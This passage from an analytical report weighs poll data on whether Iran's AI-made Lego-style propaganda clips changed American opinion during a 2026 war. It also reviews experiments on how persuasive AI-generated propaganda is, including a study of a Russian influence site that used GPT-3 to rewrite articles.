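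Casualties are another possible cause. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait just before Marist's first survey, as PBS News noted, so the starting figure already included some of that effect. The summer offers a clearer example. Ramsay and Gallagher report that Trump's overall approval stayed flat for months during the truce, then began to fall again in late July after renewed fighting killed several Americans. *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) also describes a slight drop that month in approval of his handling of Iran.

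Ramsay and Gallagher warn against explaining everything by fuel prices. Some objections to the war were older or broader. In CNN's poll at the start of the war, only 27 percent thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy before attacking, and 62 percent wanted Trump to need Congress's approval for further action. By 8 April, 42 percent told YouGov that the administration had done no planning for the closure of the strait. Americans could have formed all these opinions without seeing the clips.

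Comparing age groups provides further but weaker evidence. Young adults use TikTok much more than older adults, so if the clips had a large effect, young adults should have been noticeably more hostile to the war. In the University of Maryland's poll of 15 to 21 May, 55 percent of people under 35 thought the war had done American interests more harm than good, compared with 57 percent of everyone else. However, young people were more likely to say they didn't know who was winning, and their views may already have differed from older people's before the war.

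Flat polls cannot rule out a small effect. If a tenth of American adults saw at least one clip, and one in 20 of those viewers turned against the war as a result, national opposition would rise by half a percentage point. That is more than a million people, but too small a change for any of these polls to detect. The polls make a large effect on national opinion unlikely, unless something else pushed opinion the other way at the same time.

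### What Americans thought of Iran

The clips also made the more specific claim that Iran had won, but few Americans agreed. Ramsay and Gallagher report that on 8 April, the day after the ceasefire, 17 percent told YouGov that Iran was winning and 34 percent that the United States was. In the Chicago Council's poll in early May, 16 percent thought Iran had the advantage and 36 percent thought the United States did. YouGov got almost the same result later in the spring. Most of the other respondents saw no winner, which was still bad for Trump.

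The taco joke also had limited support. YouGov reported that few Americans expected Trump to back down in its poll of 20 to 23 March, taken about two weeks before he agreed to the truce. In the same poll, 55 percent expected Israel to benefit from the war and 59 percent expected the United States to suffer. The clips that most emphasised Israel's influence came out in April, so they followed a view that many Americans already held.

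In the YouGov survey that ended on 2 March, 4 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of Iran's government and 75 percent had an unfavourable one. For the Iranian people, the figures were 53 and 20 percent. The songs of 30 April and 2 May, which appealed to ordinary people in both countries, therefore drew on a sympathy that many Americans already had. No pollster seems to have repeated the question afterwards.

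One survey series seems to show a softer view of Iran. Napolitan News Service (2026), an American polling outlet, found in a survey of 11 and 12 May that 56 percent of voters called Iran an enemy. Among Democrats, 44 percent did, down 20 points from January. But the share who called Russia an enemy had also fallen, by 17 points, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *Iran War Tanks Americans’ View Of Israel As An Ally* (2026) reports a similar fall for China. Explosive Media's clips are very unlikely to have improved the reputations of all three countries equally.

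The series also looks unstable. In May, 8 percent of voters called Iran an ally, and nine days later Napolitan News Service put the figure at 3 percent. The difference is too large to be chance alone. The second survey asked about a different list of countries, including Italy and Argentina, and comparing Iran with those countries may have affected the answers.

The same pollster recorded a much larger change for Israel, which 58 percent of voters called an ally in March and 33 percent in May. This is the largest shift in any of these polls towards a view the clips promoted, and it happened while they were portraying Israel as Trump's master. However, fighting an unpopular war alongside Israel would also be expected to lower the figure. The wording or layout of the question may have exaggerated the fall, because voters moved towards "neither" and "not sure" for Israel's enemies as well. At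 the end of May, a survey by RMG Research (2026), which does Napolitan's fieldwork, still found 49 percent with a favourable opinion of Israel, compared with 19 percent for Iran.

Other findings are in line with the clips' message but have no earlier figures for comparison. In the Chicago Council's poll, 57 percent thought the administration had not done enough to limit Iranian civilian casualties. News coverage of the Minab school strike could explain much of that result. The Institute for Global Affairs (2026) reported in May that Americans blamed Washington as much as Tehran. Neither organisation asked about propaganda.

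### The claim that Iran won the propaganda war

Al Jazeera said in the headline of its April report that the Lego videos had "won" the narrative war against Trump. Sima Aghazadeh wrote in an essay for the Middle East Institute, NUS, that the clips show how a state with limited resources can "win the propaganda war". According to Tabriz, Iranian officials went further and claimed victory in the minds of the public.

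404 Media supported its own version of the claim with the 61 percent disapproval in Pew's March survey. Pew finished that survey on 22 March, when the first clip was two weeks old and the "L.O.S.E.R." rap was probably not yet out. The figure also combines 90 percent disapproval among Democrats with 30 percent among Republicans, and what people already thought of Trump explains most of that gap. In the New York Times average that Ramsay and Gallagher cite, his overall approval fell over the year before the war, from 50 percent at his inauguration to 41 percent just before the first strikes. It fell only two more points by the ceasefire.

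RTÉ's account of the connection is more convincing. The broadcaster reported that the videos "landed on fertile ground" because the war was unpopular, so public opinion helped the clips more than they changed it. Both effects may have occurred to some extent, but the dates clearly support only the first.

Iran can fairly claim that its videos were talked about more than the White House's. But the two sides were not quite competing, because Linvill told RTÉ that the White House was aiming at Trump's own base and reaching it. The polls are strong evidence that the clips did not persuade Americans that Iran was in the right or had won the war.

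Emma Briant, the propaganda expert, suggested that the clips had succeeded in a different way, by helping to change the subject. She told RTÉ that people had stopped talking about "just how evil the Iranian regime is" and were talking about Trump and the war instead, though she gave most of the credit to Trump for starting the war. A poll about people's opinions would not necessarily show that change.

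### Experiments on AI-made propaganda

The best way to measure the clips' effect would be to show them to a random half of a large group, show the other half something unrelated, and compare the two halves' opinions right afterward and some weeks later. No researcher seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest real case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill, studied it in *Generative propaganda* (2025). Until September 2023 the site mostly copied other outlets' articles. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a political slant. The researchers could date the change because some of the published articles contained fragments of the instructions given to GPT-3.

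The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, and on a wider range of subjects. Other things at the site may have changed at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the difference.

The team then ran an experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Participants read an article and rated their agreement with its main argument on a five-point scale. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible whichever period the article came from. AI had let the operation publish far more without making each article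 noticeably less persuasive.

Wack and colleagues took much of their method from an earlier study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, propaganda written by AI moved opinion by 21.2 percentage points in an experiment of this type with 8,221 participants, and real covert propaganda written by people moved it by 23.

Effects of that size would transform an election or a war if they carried over to ordinary life, but there are good reasons to doubt that they would. Researchers paid participants to read a whole article, while a TikTok user can leave after a second. Participants also answered immediately, before the effect could fade or anyone could contradict the article. DC Weekly hid its Russian origin, whereas the Lego-style clips are openly pro-Iran, so a viewer can discount them as enemy propaganda. And an article makes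 an argument that a reader can accept or reject, while much of a clip is jokes and insults.

In some ways, the clips had a better chance of persuading people than a message read once in a survey. A fan may watch several of them, hear the songs again on Spotify and get the next one from a friend.

*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared how an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI images, and a short text about the same foreign policy scenario affected people's emotions and policy preferences. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effect, but its effect was about the same as the plain long text's and marginally weaker than that of the long text with images. All three had a stronger effect than the short text. The video was meant to be realistic rather than funny, so the experiment is weak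 evidence about satire, but it suggests that AI video has no automatic advantage over text once people are paying attention. The Lego-style clips may have an advantage over a long article only because people choose to watch them.

Getting people to act is a separate problem from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which participants interacted with an AI system. The experiments found no correlation between the system's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The paper suggests that getting exposure or engagement may be the main obstacle, and warns that studies of attitudes alone can miss people who already agree but have not yet acted. Explosive Media had plenty of exposure and an audience that largely agreed with it about Trump. Some viewers could therefore have joined a march or argued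 with a relative because of a clip, even though polls stayed steady.

Evidence that the clips changed people's behaviour is scarce. People shared them and some took the images to protests, but there is no known case of an American soldier refusing to serve because of one. The most dramatic claim is Explosive Media's unproven story, reported by Gooya News, about a donor in the US military.
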